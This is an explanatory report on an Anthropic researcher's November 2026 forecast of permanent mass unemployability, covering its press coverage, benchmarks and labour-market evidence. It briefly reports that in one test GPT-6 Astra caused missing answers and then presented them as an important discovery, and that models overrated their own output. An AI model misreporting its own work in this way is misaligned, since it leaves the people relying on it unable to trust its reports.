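# Tao Lin's November 2026 forecast that almost everyone will become permanently unemployable

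## What Tao Lin said and how it was reported

Tao Lin is a researcher at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. In an interview published by the nonprofit Palisade Research on 15 November 2026, he predicted that AI would leave almost everyone on Earth permanently unable to find paid work and dependent on the state for an income. He expected people to lose their present jobs, move briefly into other occupations, and then be unable to find work in any occupation. News sites in the United States, India, Serbia, China and Britain reported the forecast within ten days. Anthropic was selling shares to the public for the first time that same week, and much of the argument about Lin's remarks has been about the timing.

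### The speaker and the setting

Lin had been at Anthropic for about a year and a half, according to Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* (2026), the fullest account of the interview in the Indian press. He previously worked on automated alignment research, which uses AI systems to study how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and on AI control, the search for ways to keep an AI system from doing damage even if its goals turn out to be bad. He now works on safeguards, on a team that monitors the requests people make to Claude and blocks harmful ones, such as requests for help with weapons or hacking. He is apparently not related to the American novelist and poet of the same name.

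Palisade Research studies what current AI systems can do as attackers, to understand the risk of people permanently losing control of AI. Filan (2024) described it this way in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, an interview with Palisade's director, who had earlier helped build Anthropic's information security team. Palisade also publishes long conversations with people in the field. In its *Do AI Models Lie on Purpose?* (2026), for example, Ladish talked to the head of another research group about deception by AI models.

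Lin spoke briefly about employment, beginning about fifteen minutes into an hour-long conversation, after the interviewer asked whether he expected AI to take over. He put the chance below 50 percent, then called mass job loss the "most predictable effect". He was comparing two outcomes, and the published extracts contain very little economic argument for the forecast.

### Which words are his

Palisade released the interview as a video, and the quotations in print come from writers who transcribed parts of it. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable”*, quoted the central passage for the technology site Futurism. Lin spoke of "everyone losing their current jobs", then of "everyone needing to move to a new occupation briefly". "Sometime after that", he said, they would be "completely unemployable" and have "no hope of ever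 finding employment again".

The transcription in GOLIKEHELLMACHINE's blog post *Who is Work For?* (2026) is almost the same, but it has "different occupation" instead of "new occupation", and the blogger notes having lightly edited it. It also includes more of what Lin said. After a gap that the blogger marked, Lin called it "very likely" that "pretty much all humans on Earth will become permanently unemployable", said that they would have to live on government welfare, and added that "human employment will go away". Wilkins's version of that sentence lacks "permanently", but the word appears in one of the X posts that spread the clip on 17 November, which are collected in Mark's *Anthropic researcher says AI could make nearly everyone unemployable* (2026). The difference doesn't change the meaning, since having no hope of ever finding employment again already implies permanence.

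Several other parts of the forecast have been published mainly as paraphrase. Free Press Journal paraphrased Lin's definition of the AI he had in mind, his date for it, his statement that the date was a personal view, and his call for AI companies to slow down. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported that Lin thought the chance of large-scale unemployment in 2027 extremely low, because robots could not spread fast enough. The news portal ifeng (凤凰网) carried that report as *Anthropic研究员预测2027年底AI在几乎所有领域超越顶尖专家* (2026). ITHome translated and condensed Lin's English, so the strength of "extremely low" may be Lin's or the translator's.

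Free Press Journal reported that Lin cautioned the change would not come overnight, because companies would first have to design better robots and then build billions of them. Two outlets reported this reason, so it is better supported than the year, though neither quoted him directly on it.

### Unemployed and unemployable

Official statistics count people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and are looking for it. Unemployment is usually temporary, and employers eventually hire most unemployed people.

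In this report, "unemployable" means unable to find work that pays enough to live on, however willing one is to take it. Lin did not define the word in the published extracts, but he linked it to having no hope of a job and needing money from the state, which fits this meaning. The definition applies whether or not a person is looking for work. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking, so it could stay modest even in a country with a great many unemployable people. The share of adults who have a job would be a better test of the forecast, though it would still miss some cases, because a person who earns very little from occasional work counts as employed in the statistics but is unemployable in this sense.

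The phrase "mass unemployment" in the 2027 remark is vaguer. It suggests joblessness well above that of an ordinary recession, but Lin gave no number in his reported remarks. A reader who sets the threshold at 12 percent and one who sets it at 40 percent could disagree about whether mass unemployment had occurred in a given year.

Lin did define "broadly superhuman AI". Free Press Journal reported that he meant AI that equals or surpasses the top human specialist in nearly any field, and that his examples were programming, filmmaking and politics. This is a demanding standard because it compares AI with the best person in each field, not with a typical employee. The definition covers only ability, not what such a system would cost to run or how soon employers would use it.

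### The forecast link by link

Lin described a chain of events in which AI reaches a certain level, people lose their jobs, they move, they run out of places to move to, and the state supports them. Lin gave more dates and probabilities for some steps than for others.

| Link | Date | Probability | Form in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes broadly superhuman | About 1.3 years, roughly the end of 2027 | None reported | Paraphrase |
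| People lose their current jobs | None | "Most predictable effect", no figure | Quotation |
| They move to another occupation | None; the stay is brief | Same phrase | Quotation |
| They become unemployable for good | "Sometime after that" | "Very likely", no figure | Quotation |
| They depend on the state | None | Same "very likely" | Quotation |
| Mass unemployment during 2027 | 2027 | Extremely low | Paraphrase in Chinese |

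Lin's only reported date, the end of 2027, is for the arrival of the technology, and no probability was reported with it. The date could be his best single guess, or the point by which he thinks the technology is more likely than not to have arrived. "Very likely" describes permanent unemployability, for which no date was reported. Combining the two produces a prediction that almost everyone will very likely be unemployable by the end of 2027, but Lin is not on record as saying this, and his remark about robots suggests otherwise.

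The published extracts give no estimate of how long Lin expected the gap to be between AI that can do almost any expert's work and an economy that has no use for people. The phrase "sometime after that" could mean two years or thirty, though the requirement for billions of robots implies more than a few months.

If broadly superhuman AI arrives only at the very end of 2027, it would probably have too little time to cause mass unemployment that year, even if it destroyed jobs very quickly. Lin's remark about 2027 therefore commits him only to the view that the weaker systems of that year will not cause mass unemployment by themselves, and not to any view about 2028 or 2029.

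Lin also said in the quoted passage that people would move briefly to a new occupation and later be unemployable, but he did not explicitly say what would end the second job. ITHome supplied the obvious explanation, that AI would take over the new positions as it had the old ones. The forecast depends on this assumption, because people who lost one job to a machine but kept the next would still be employable.

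The chain could also begin at a different point from Lin's. In *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon*, a critical reply, the technology writer Werdmuller (2026) argued that AI can take a worker's job without being better than the worker. It only has to be good enough, and cheap enough that someone decides the replacement is profitable. On that view, some people could lose their jobs well before any system beats the best experts, and others could keep theirs long afterwards if employers are slow to switch or prefer a person.

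Only two parts of the forecast have deadlines. By early 2028, it should be fairly clear whether AI has matched the best human experts in almost every field. The statistics for 2027 will show whether there was mass unemployment that year, once someone defines what level counts. The forecast gives no year for permanent unemployability, so a year without mass unemployment would not refute that part.

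### Where the coverage went astray

Most of the mistakes in the press are about timing. Wilkins wrote that Lin expected the change "in a span of mere months", but the phrase is Wilkins's own. It conflicts with Lin's reported view of 2027 and with his caveat about robots. Lin estimated that even the AI that is supposed to start the process was more than a year away.

Other reports merged the date of the technology with the date of the job losses. The headline of Sakshi Post's *AI Could Make Humans Unemployable by 2027?* (2026) applied the technology's date to the job losses. In *'All humans will become unemployable'*, for the Indian edition of the International Business Times, Gupta (2026) correctly reported that superhuman AI might come within 15 months, but the headline went straight on to the end of human jobs. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will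 Become 'Permanently Unemployable'* (2026) was more careful in places. Its text had people "eventually" becoming unemployable and a caption used "within years", but its summary line again placed unemployability beside the end of 2027.

News stories made the outcome seem sooner and less certain than Lin had forecast. Lin said "very likely" and "will". Free Press Journal wrote that people "could" become permanently unemployable, and IBTimes UK and Mark also used "could". The Serbian site Štreberi, in *Istraživač Anthropica* (2026), wrote that AI might make almost everyone unemployable.

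The date given for the technology raises a smaller puzzle. Counting 1.3 years from 15 November 2026 leads to early March 2028, and even 1.25 years, the lowest figure that rounds to 1.3, leads to mid-February. "The end of 2027" may be a loose label for early 2028, or the conversation may have taken place earlier, since 1.3 years before the end of 2027 is mid-September 2026. ITHome treated 15 November as the day of the interview, but *Istraživač Anthropica* gives it as the day of publication, so the recording could have been earlier. A difference of two months is trivial for the forecast about jobs, but the recording date matters more to the charge that Lin was trying to help Anthropic's share sale.

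### The share sale

Wilkins made that charge most directly. The interview came out days before Anthropic's public offering, which observers expected to be the largest in history. Anthropic pays its staff partly in equity that converts into common stock. The company's filings do not list individual holdings, so the size of Lin's stake is unknown, but Reuters expected the offering to create thousands of millionaires. Wilkins argued that forecasting that AI will outdo every worker on Earth makes the product sound powerful, which raises the price investors will pay, and cited the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who had called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" earlier in the year. Werdmuller similarly complained that claims that AI will end civilisation are a good way to make it seem more powerful than it is.

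Lin said that the late-2027 date was his personal forecast and not Anthropic's position. The date should therefore not be treated as company guidance, but such a disclaimer is easy to make and does not address his financial interest.

His call for a slowdown looks more substantial. According to Free Press Journal, he wanted AI companies to cut the pace of their research to about a quarter of the current rate, because the pressure to release models quickly leaves too little time for safety testing. Someone trying to raise the share price seems unlikely to ask his employer to cut the research its investors are funding by three-quarters. But by November the request was no longer daring at Anthropic. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) shows that Amodei had said in September that the speed of progress was a sign "that we need to slow down". The calls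 had not obviously held the company back, either. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Amodei did oppose stopping. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quoted him as calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lin asked for slower research, not a halt, so his position was compatible with Amodei's opposition to stopping, whatever pace Amodei had in mind. Lin also addressed AI companies in general. If all of them slowed together, Anthropic would keep roughly its present place among its rivals, and its shareholders might lose less than the figure of a quarter suggests.

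The views of Lin's colleagues are better evidence that he meant what he said. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published a month before the interview, reports a survey of Anthropic's staff and of American adults. Among the staff, 91 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Belief in fast progress and heavy job losses is therefore common where Lin works, and he had no need to invent it for the interview. The survey does not fully answer the objection, because the staff work for the same company as Lin and people who expect AI to advance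 quickly are more likely to take a job there.

If alarm about jobs was a sales strategy, the company did not follow it consistently. In July, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market. McCrory was describing the present and Lin the future, so both could be right. But McCrory's view would still be an odd message from a company trying to convince investors that its product was about to replace everyone.

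Palisade published the interview, not Lin, which makes the timing weaker evidence of his motives. If they recorded it in September, its release in the week of the share sale would be little evidence of why he made the forecast. Palisade also has a non-financial interest in the interview, because alarming statements by insiders draw attention to the risks it studies. On balance, Lin's equity is a good reason to give his word less weight than a disinterested expert's, but the claim that he shaped the forecast to raise the share price is based on little more than a coincidence of dates.

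Lin is a useful witness on how quickly AI models are improving, which is the first step in the argument, because he works every day with models closely related to unreleased ones and has spent his time at Anthropic on research and safety. The later steps concern employers, wages, factories and governments. His published background includes no work on these subjects, so his views on them carry about as much weight as any other well-informed person's.

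Whether Lin's argument is sound does not depend on Lin's motives. GOLIKEHELLMACHINE, a blogger who has worked in training and operations for more than two decades, criticised the argument itself, accusing AI researchers of confusing the end of particular jobs with the end of work, and of overlooking the people who clean their offices, maintain their lifts and make their coffee. The second charge does not quite fit Lin, who reportedly said that physical labour would hold out until companies had built billions of robots. The distinction between jobs and work is still a serious one. Typing pools and switchboards disappeared, and the people who would have staffed them found other things to do. Lin's forecast requires this pattern to stop. Whether it will stop depends on what AI can take over within a job, what it costs, and what is left for people to do.

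## How AI takes over a job

Most jobs consist of many tasks, and AI takes them over one at a time. AI first has to be able to do a task, do it reliably, and do it for less than a person costs. The employer then has to reorganise the work around it and hire fewer people or dismiss some of the staff. Economists call the loss of a job to a machine that does its tasks displacement. Lin's "most predictable effect" is displacement in nearly every workplace in the world, and each of those workplaces would have to go through all of these steps.

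### Where the steps can stall

Limited ability is a smaller obstacle to AI taking over cognitive work, the kind a person can do through a computer, than it was a year ago. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management professor Mollick (2026) described his early trials of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model. He judged that it almost equalled most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, though it still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks. He noted that this standard leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. For example, a model can write an estate agent's listings and answer enquiries, but a person still has to show buyers the property.

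Reliability is harder. If a model drafts contracts and one in ten contains a serious mistake, someone who knows enough law to notice it has to read all ten, so the firm still employs a lawyer. The firm saves only the difference between the time needed to write a contract and the time needed to check one. Checking a program against its tests is quick, but checking a research plan may take nearly as long as redoing the work.

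An AI system can do a task well enough and still be too expensive for an employer to use. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), written for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, says that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $40 per million tokens of output, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that price a short answer costs a few cents, but an agent, an AI system that works through a long series of steps by itself, may read and write millions of tokens on one project. If a person would do the same work for $30, using the agent may save the employer nothing.

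Even when an employer has a cheap and reliable system, someone must connect it to the firm's records, decide who answers for its mistakes, and divide up the remaining work. If AI takes over 30 percent of the work of each of ten clerks, it has not taken over anyone's whole job. The employer can manage with seven clerks only by regrouping the remaining work into seven full jobs, which is easy if the clerks do similar work in one office and hard if each covers a different branch.

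These obstacles produce an adoption lag, the time between AI becoming able to do a task and employers using it for that task. A new firm can organise itself around AI from the start, so its lag may be a few months. A hospital or a ministry, with old computer systems and legal duties, may need years. Lin's late-2027 date for broadly superhuman AI does not include this lag.

Someone then has to decide to replace the worker. Werdmuller, who argued that AI need only be good enough and cheap enough to take a person's job, called the replacement "an entirely human decision". His example was McClatchy, an American newspaper company that had made deep cuts to its newsrooms and planned to rebuild itself around AI. If dismissing people is expensive, an employer may keep them even though AI could do their work. Werdmuller worried more about employers who overestimate AI and dismiss people whose work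 it can't yet do. Those employers may have to hire again later, but the workers will already have lost their jobs.

### Why cheaper work can mean more workers

An employer who needs fewer hours for each product may still end up with more staff if customers buy enough extra. This depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose AI halves the labour needed to build a small website, and competition among designers halves the price. If the elasticity is 1, total employment stays the same. At 0.5, sales rise by about 41 percent, but each site needs half the labour, so employment falls by about 29 percent. At 1.5, sales nearly triple and employment rises by about 41 percent.

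Employment in an occupation can rise for years as AI takes over more of it, provided that prices fall and people still do part of the work. If firms keep the savings as profit, customers have no reason to buy more. Prices can't fall to zero, because computing power and electricity always cost something. Sales of websites, for example, therefore stop growing at some point, while the labour in each site continues to shrink. Employment can then fall quickly when little is left for people to do. Lin's forecast concerns this last stage, so rising employment today would not refute it.

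AI's current effect on the whole economy may well be positive. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, Pinheiro (2026) modelled AI as a separate kind of capital alongside equipment and skilled and unskilled labour. He estimated that AI complements the combination of skilled labour and equipment, so more of one raises the value of the other. In his model, the economy grows when the price of AI falls. But it contracts when AI's share of production rises and its price stays the same, because firms then depend more on an input that is still scarce. Pinheiro found that AI's share of production remains small, so his estimate is weak evidence about an economy in which AI could do almost everything.

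### Whole pieces of paid work

The most direct way to measure how far AI has got along this chain is to give it complete jobs that somebody once paid for. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index to do this, because AI was progressing rapidly on tests of knowledge and reasoning but it was unclear how much economic value it could produce. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI run the index.

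The index contains 240 self-contained freelance projects from 23 fields, according to *Remote Labor Index*, a guide to the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The fields include software, architecture, data analysis, game development and video animation. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, so an average project took about 25 hours and cost about $580. An agent attempts each project from start to finish, and judges compare the result with what a client could expect from a professional. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work meets that standard.

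The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Part of the rise came from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. In November Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent at high effort, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

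Suppose a client lets AI try a job first and hires a freelancer, at the average fee of $583, only if the AI fails. This saves money on average if running the AI and checking its work cost less than the fee multiplied by the AI's chance of success.

| Best published result | Automation rate | Most an attempt can cost and still pay |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | $15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | $24 |
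| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | $92 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $241 |

In October 2025, the client would have lost money by paying a specialist for even an hour of checking. By November 2026, the client could afford several hours. The table is based on the assumption that AI is equally likely to succeed on every project. AI probably does better on the shorter and cheaper ones, which would make the true sums lower. Still, employers who sensibly ignored AI a year ago have reason to reconsider it, and even a score far below 100 percent can already change whom they pay.

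Epoch AI's researchers ran a smaller, stricter test using tasks from their own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand over the task, but at 65 percent a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

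The failures were often errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models being tested. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow.

Newer models did better in November, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work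 by people. This is a serious weakness for employers hoping to save on checking, because they can't trust a model that overrates its own work to approve it.

One model could finish 41 percent of the index's freelance projects, which come with everything the worker needs, but none of Epoch's tasks, which require an employee to gather context and guess what colleagues will find useful. Epoch's sample is also tiny, and the zero partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. If researchers drop each task once AI has mastered it, the remaining tasks will always look safe. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

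### Why short tests make AI look closer to replacing people

Models that fail at Epoch's tasks do extremely well on most conventional tests. Hong and colleagues gave several reasons for the gap. Test designers usually want to compare new models with old ones, not with people, and they favour questions that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their models for a particular test. Conventional tests don't measure whether a model can find the right files, notice that an instruction makes no sense, or abandon a plan that isn't working.

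Models are also less likely to complete longer projects, because each step is another chance to fail. If a project has 50 essential steps and a model gets each one right 98 percent of the time, it completes the project only about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 61 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them, though real agents sometimes do. Still, it explains how a model can score almost perfectly on short questions and poorly on long projects. It also explains how a tiny improvement on short questions can accompany a large one on long projects, such as the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year.

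The two leading models in November provide further evidence that short tests miss something. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, so an employer choosing between them by those scores would have seen almost no difference. Yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own tasks.

### What the 68 percent figure measures

ITHome's report on Lin's remarks, published on 凤凰网, included an Anthropic finding that 68 percent of observed Claude use involves tasks that AI could in theory do alone. ITHome added that this does not necessarily mean AI will replace the jobs concerned.

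The 68 percent figure comes from Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), which combined ratings of what language models could do in theory with records of what people actually ask Claude to do. The ratings come from earlier work by the economist Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They gave a task the top rating if a language model, without extra software, would let a person do it at the same quality in half the time or less. "Alone" in the 68 percent figure therefore refers to a person using a language model without extra software.

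The figure is also a share of Claude's use, not of jobs or of the work people do. Imagine an economy of 100 workers in which two programmers send Claude 68 of every 100 requests, all for tasks with the top rating, while everyone else's requests are for tasks with lower ratings. The figure would be 68 percent, even though 98 of the workers made no requests for top-rated tasks. People also mostly bring Claude work it can help with, so we would expect a high percentage even if AI could do only a small part of the economy's tasks.

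Anthropic proposed a different measure for the risk to jobs, "observed exposure", which gives more weight to work-related uses and to uses in which Claude does a task instead of helping someone with it. Its researchers found that actual use covers only a fraction of what is theoretically feasible, which reflects the adoption lag. They counted only Claude, so including other companies' models would narrow the gap somewhat. Workers in the most exposed occupations were more likely to be older, female, well educated and well paid, and official projections show those occupations growing more slowly up to 2034. The researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers.

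### The newest unemployment figures

American unemployment is low. In November 2026 the rate was 4.0 percent, with 6.9 million people unemployed, and 59.3 percent of adults had a job, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the official figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the October rate at 4.1 percent.

Hiring has been weak, however. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, and that official statisticians had cut their earlier counts for September and October by 78,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the fall in unemployment to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year.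 Retirement, lower immigration and people giving up on finding work can all shrink a labour force, and the headline figures do not separate these causes.

The November figures contain little evidence that AI caused the job losses. The largest losses that Rainey listed were 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality and 13,000 in transport and warehousing, where much of the work is physical. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by heavy investment in AI, so for now building AI employs people. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the hiring stall to high interest rates and inflation. Employers' own accounts are a little more worrying. *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's October field report found the first job losses from AI in five of its 12 districts, before any appeared in the national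 data.

National totals can hide job losses in a few occupations. To find these losses, economists compare occupations that AI could strongly affect with occupations that it could not. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hits all occupations equally. Two other explanations are harder to rule out because they involve changes that fell heavily on the same office and software jobs that are most exposed to AI. Central banks raised interest rates sharply from 2022, and technology firms cut back at about the same time after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

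### Longer searches for work

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Cleveland Fed commentary, found that unemployment since late 2022 had risen more in occupations whose tasks are more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing or leaving their jobs any faster.

Slower hiring can raise unemployment even without more dismissals. In a stable labour market, the unemployment rate is roughly *s*/(*s* + *f*), where *s* is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find a job. If *s* is 1 percent and *f* is 25 percent, the rate is 3.8 percent. If *f* then falls to 20 percent and *s* stays the same, the rate rises to 4.8 percent, an increase that would not show up in news about layoffs.

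Kaymak's pattern fits AI, but it also fits high interest rates, since software firms also stop hiring before they dismiss people when borrowing is expensive. Borovičková and Macaluso, two economists at the Richmond Fed, tried to work out how much of the change AI could explain. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), they confirmed that job finding had slowed more in highly exposed occupations. But in a companion piece, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculated that less-exposed workers accounted for about half of the national decline since mid-2023. They concluded that AI exposure was an important cause but not the dominant one. The other half of the decline cannot all be attributed to AI, because whatever is slowing hiring for everyone else also affects exposed workers.

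Something other than an ordinary slowdown seems to be happening. The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026) reported that job-finding among unemployed people had fallen especially sharply for graduates and those of prime working age, which is unusual while the economy is growing. Graduates do more of the work that AI can do, but also more of the work that firms expanded during the pandemic, so this evidence narrows the possible explanations without showing which is right.

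### Young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarised the August revision of their study "Canaries in the Coal Mine?". Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 percent in the data up to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the study found no widespread displacement across the economy.

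The 19 percent is the gap between young people's employment in the exposed and the least exposed occupations, not the share of their jobs that have disappeared. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young people fell by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the least exposed. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19 percent. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the least exposed occupations. Some of that growth may consist of young people who took other work when they couldn't get the job they wanted, in which case the gap counts them twice, as a loss in the exposed occupations and a gain in the least exposed.

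Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the rival explanations more thoroughly than the other studies. The gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they accounted for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It kept widening after interest rates peaked. They also found that by November 2022 the position of exposed young workers relative to others had already returned to roughly its earlier level, so the later fall is more than a correction of pandemic hiring.

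They also found that employment of young people fell mainly in occupations where people tend to use AI to do the task itself, and was flat or rising where AI mostly helps the worker. Young people also lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on what people learn through practice. High interest rates would not obviously produce either pattern.

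The authors still did not call AI the proven cause. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the divergence began before many people used generative AI, and their estimates are larger than those from national surveys. Results that account for each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction but vary with the statistical method. Remote work is another possible cause, even though they tested for it. CIO Dive described New York Fed research in which unemployment in jobs that people can do remotely rose by one percentage point among younger workers and fell slightly among older ones. At one large company, managers seemed willing to train beginners who sat nearby but reluctant to hire them for remote teams.

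Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found a fall in junior employment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). They compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not, so their result does not depend on ratings of whole occupations. But firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, and may have planned to hire fewer beginners anyway.

### Where the studies disagree

Economists at Yale's Budget Lab found a much smaller effect. In an article for Brookings, they measured how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should have fallen, but it stayed broadly stable. They reached a similar result in their June 2026 update, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, with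 no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. The occupational mix had shifted slightly faster than after the arrival of computers and the internet, but not enough to count as a break with the past.

The Stanford team tries to subtract the effects of interest rates and pandemic hiring, while the Budget Lab compares the total change, from all causes, with earlier periods. If the total is unremarkable, a very large effect from AI is unlikely, though this method could miss an effect that some other change offset.

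The two results are compatible because young workers in exposed occupations are a small group. The Dallas Fed found that the most exposed occupations' share of young workers' employment fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. People aged 20 to 24 make up only about 9 percent of the labour force, so this 0.9-point drop amounts to less than a tenth of a percentage point across the whole labour force, too little to notice in a national rate.

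Researchers disagree about whether unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI. Kaymak found that it had, while the Yale and Anthropic researchers found no clear connection. Fortune (2025) reported that the St. Louis Fed had found a correlation of 0.57 between AI exposure and rising unemployment across occupations, but this simple comparison could not separate AI from anything else that had affected computing jobs. The Dallas Fed's economists agreed with Kaymak that layoffs were not the cause, but they did not find that slower job finding among the unemployed explained the weak job market for young people either.

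Part of that difference may come from how statisticians assign unemployed people to occupations. They use each person's last job, so a graduate who has never worked belongs to no occupation. A drop in hiring of such graduates would therefore show up in payroll data but not in a comparison of unemployment by occupation. Kaymak's commentary is also the newest of these studies, so it may use later data.

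Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, though the size of the reduction is still uncertain. They give little support to the idea that AI is already causing large-scale dismissals. But they are a poor guide to what the newest models will do, because the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was 4.17 percent until the middle of 2026, and employers had barely had time to react to anything better.

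So far, the order of events has also differed from Lin's forecast. He expected people to lose the jobs they have, but employers have mostly stopped offering jobs to beginners instead. Leaving a job unfilled avoids severance pay and disputes. It is also harder to detect, because a graduate who is never hired isn't counted in layoffs, and if she stops looking for work, she isn't counted as unemployed either.

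## Moving to a new job that is then automated

People who lose a job to AI, or never get a first one, can look for a different kind of work. Lin expected almost everyone to do this and then lose the new job to AI as well. Earlier machines did not cause this, and economists have a fairly detailed explanation of why.

### Old tasks and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the model that many economists use to explain why employment has survived. In the model, production is a range of tasks, from the oldest at *N* − 1 to the newest at *N*. Machines do every task up to a point *I* and people do the rest, so people's share is *N* − *I*. Automation raises *I*. New tasks raise *N* and replace the oldest ones.

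Suppose people do 60 percent of the range, and *I* and *N* both rise by 0.02 a year. After 30 years machines do every task that people did at the start, but people still do 60 percent of the range because new tasks have replaced the ones they lost. The model therefore includes the middle part of Lin's forecast, in which workers move to new tasks and machines later take those as well. In the model, this can continue indefinitely without mass unemployment. People run out of work only if *I* keeps rising faster than *N*.

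Automation can also raise demand for the tasks that people keep, because cheaper production leaves customers with more to spend, and some of that money pays for human work. Employment suffers most when a machine is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces, because the worker loses the task and almost no money is saved to spend elsewhere. New tasks are better for workers because, in the model, they always raise both the demand for labour and the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers.

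The balance between displacement and new tasks had begun to shift before people used chatbots at work. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slow growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

### New occupations since 1940

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that most current employment is in specialties that appeared after 1940. The researchers compared successive editions of an index that American census staff use to classify the job descriptions people write on their forms. "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. The Wright brothers described themselves as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventors in 1910.

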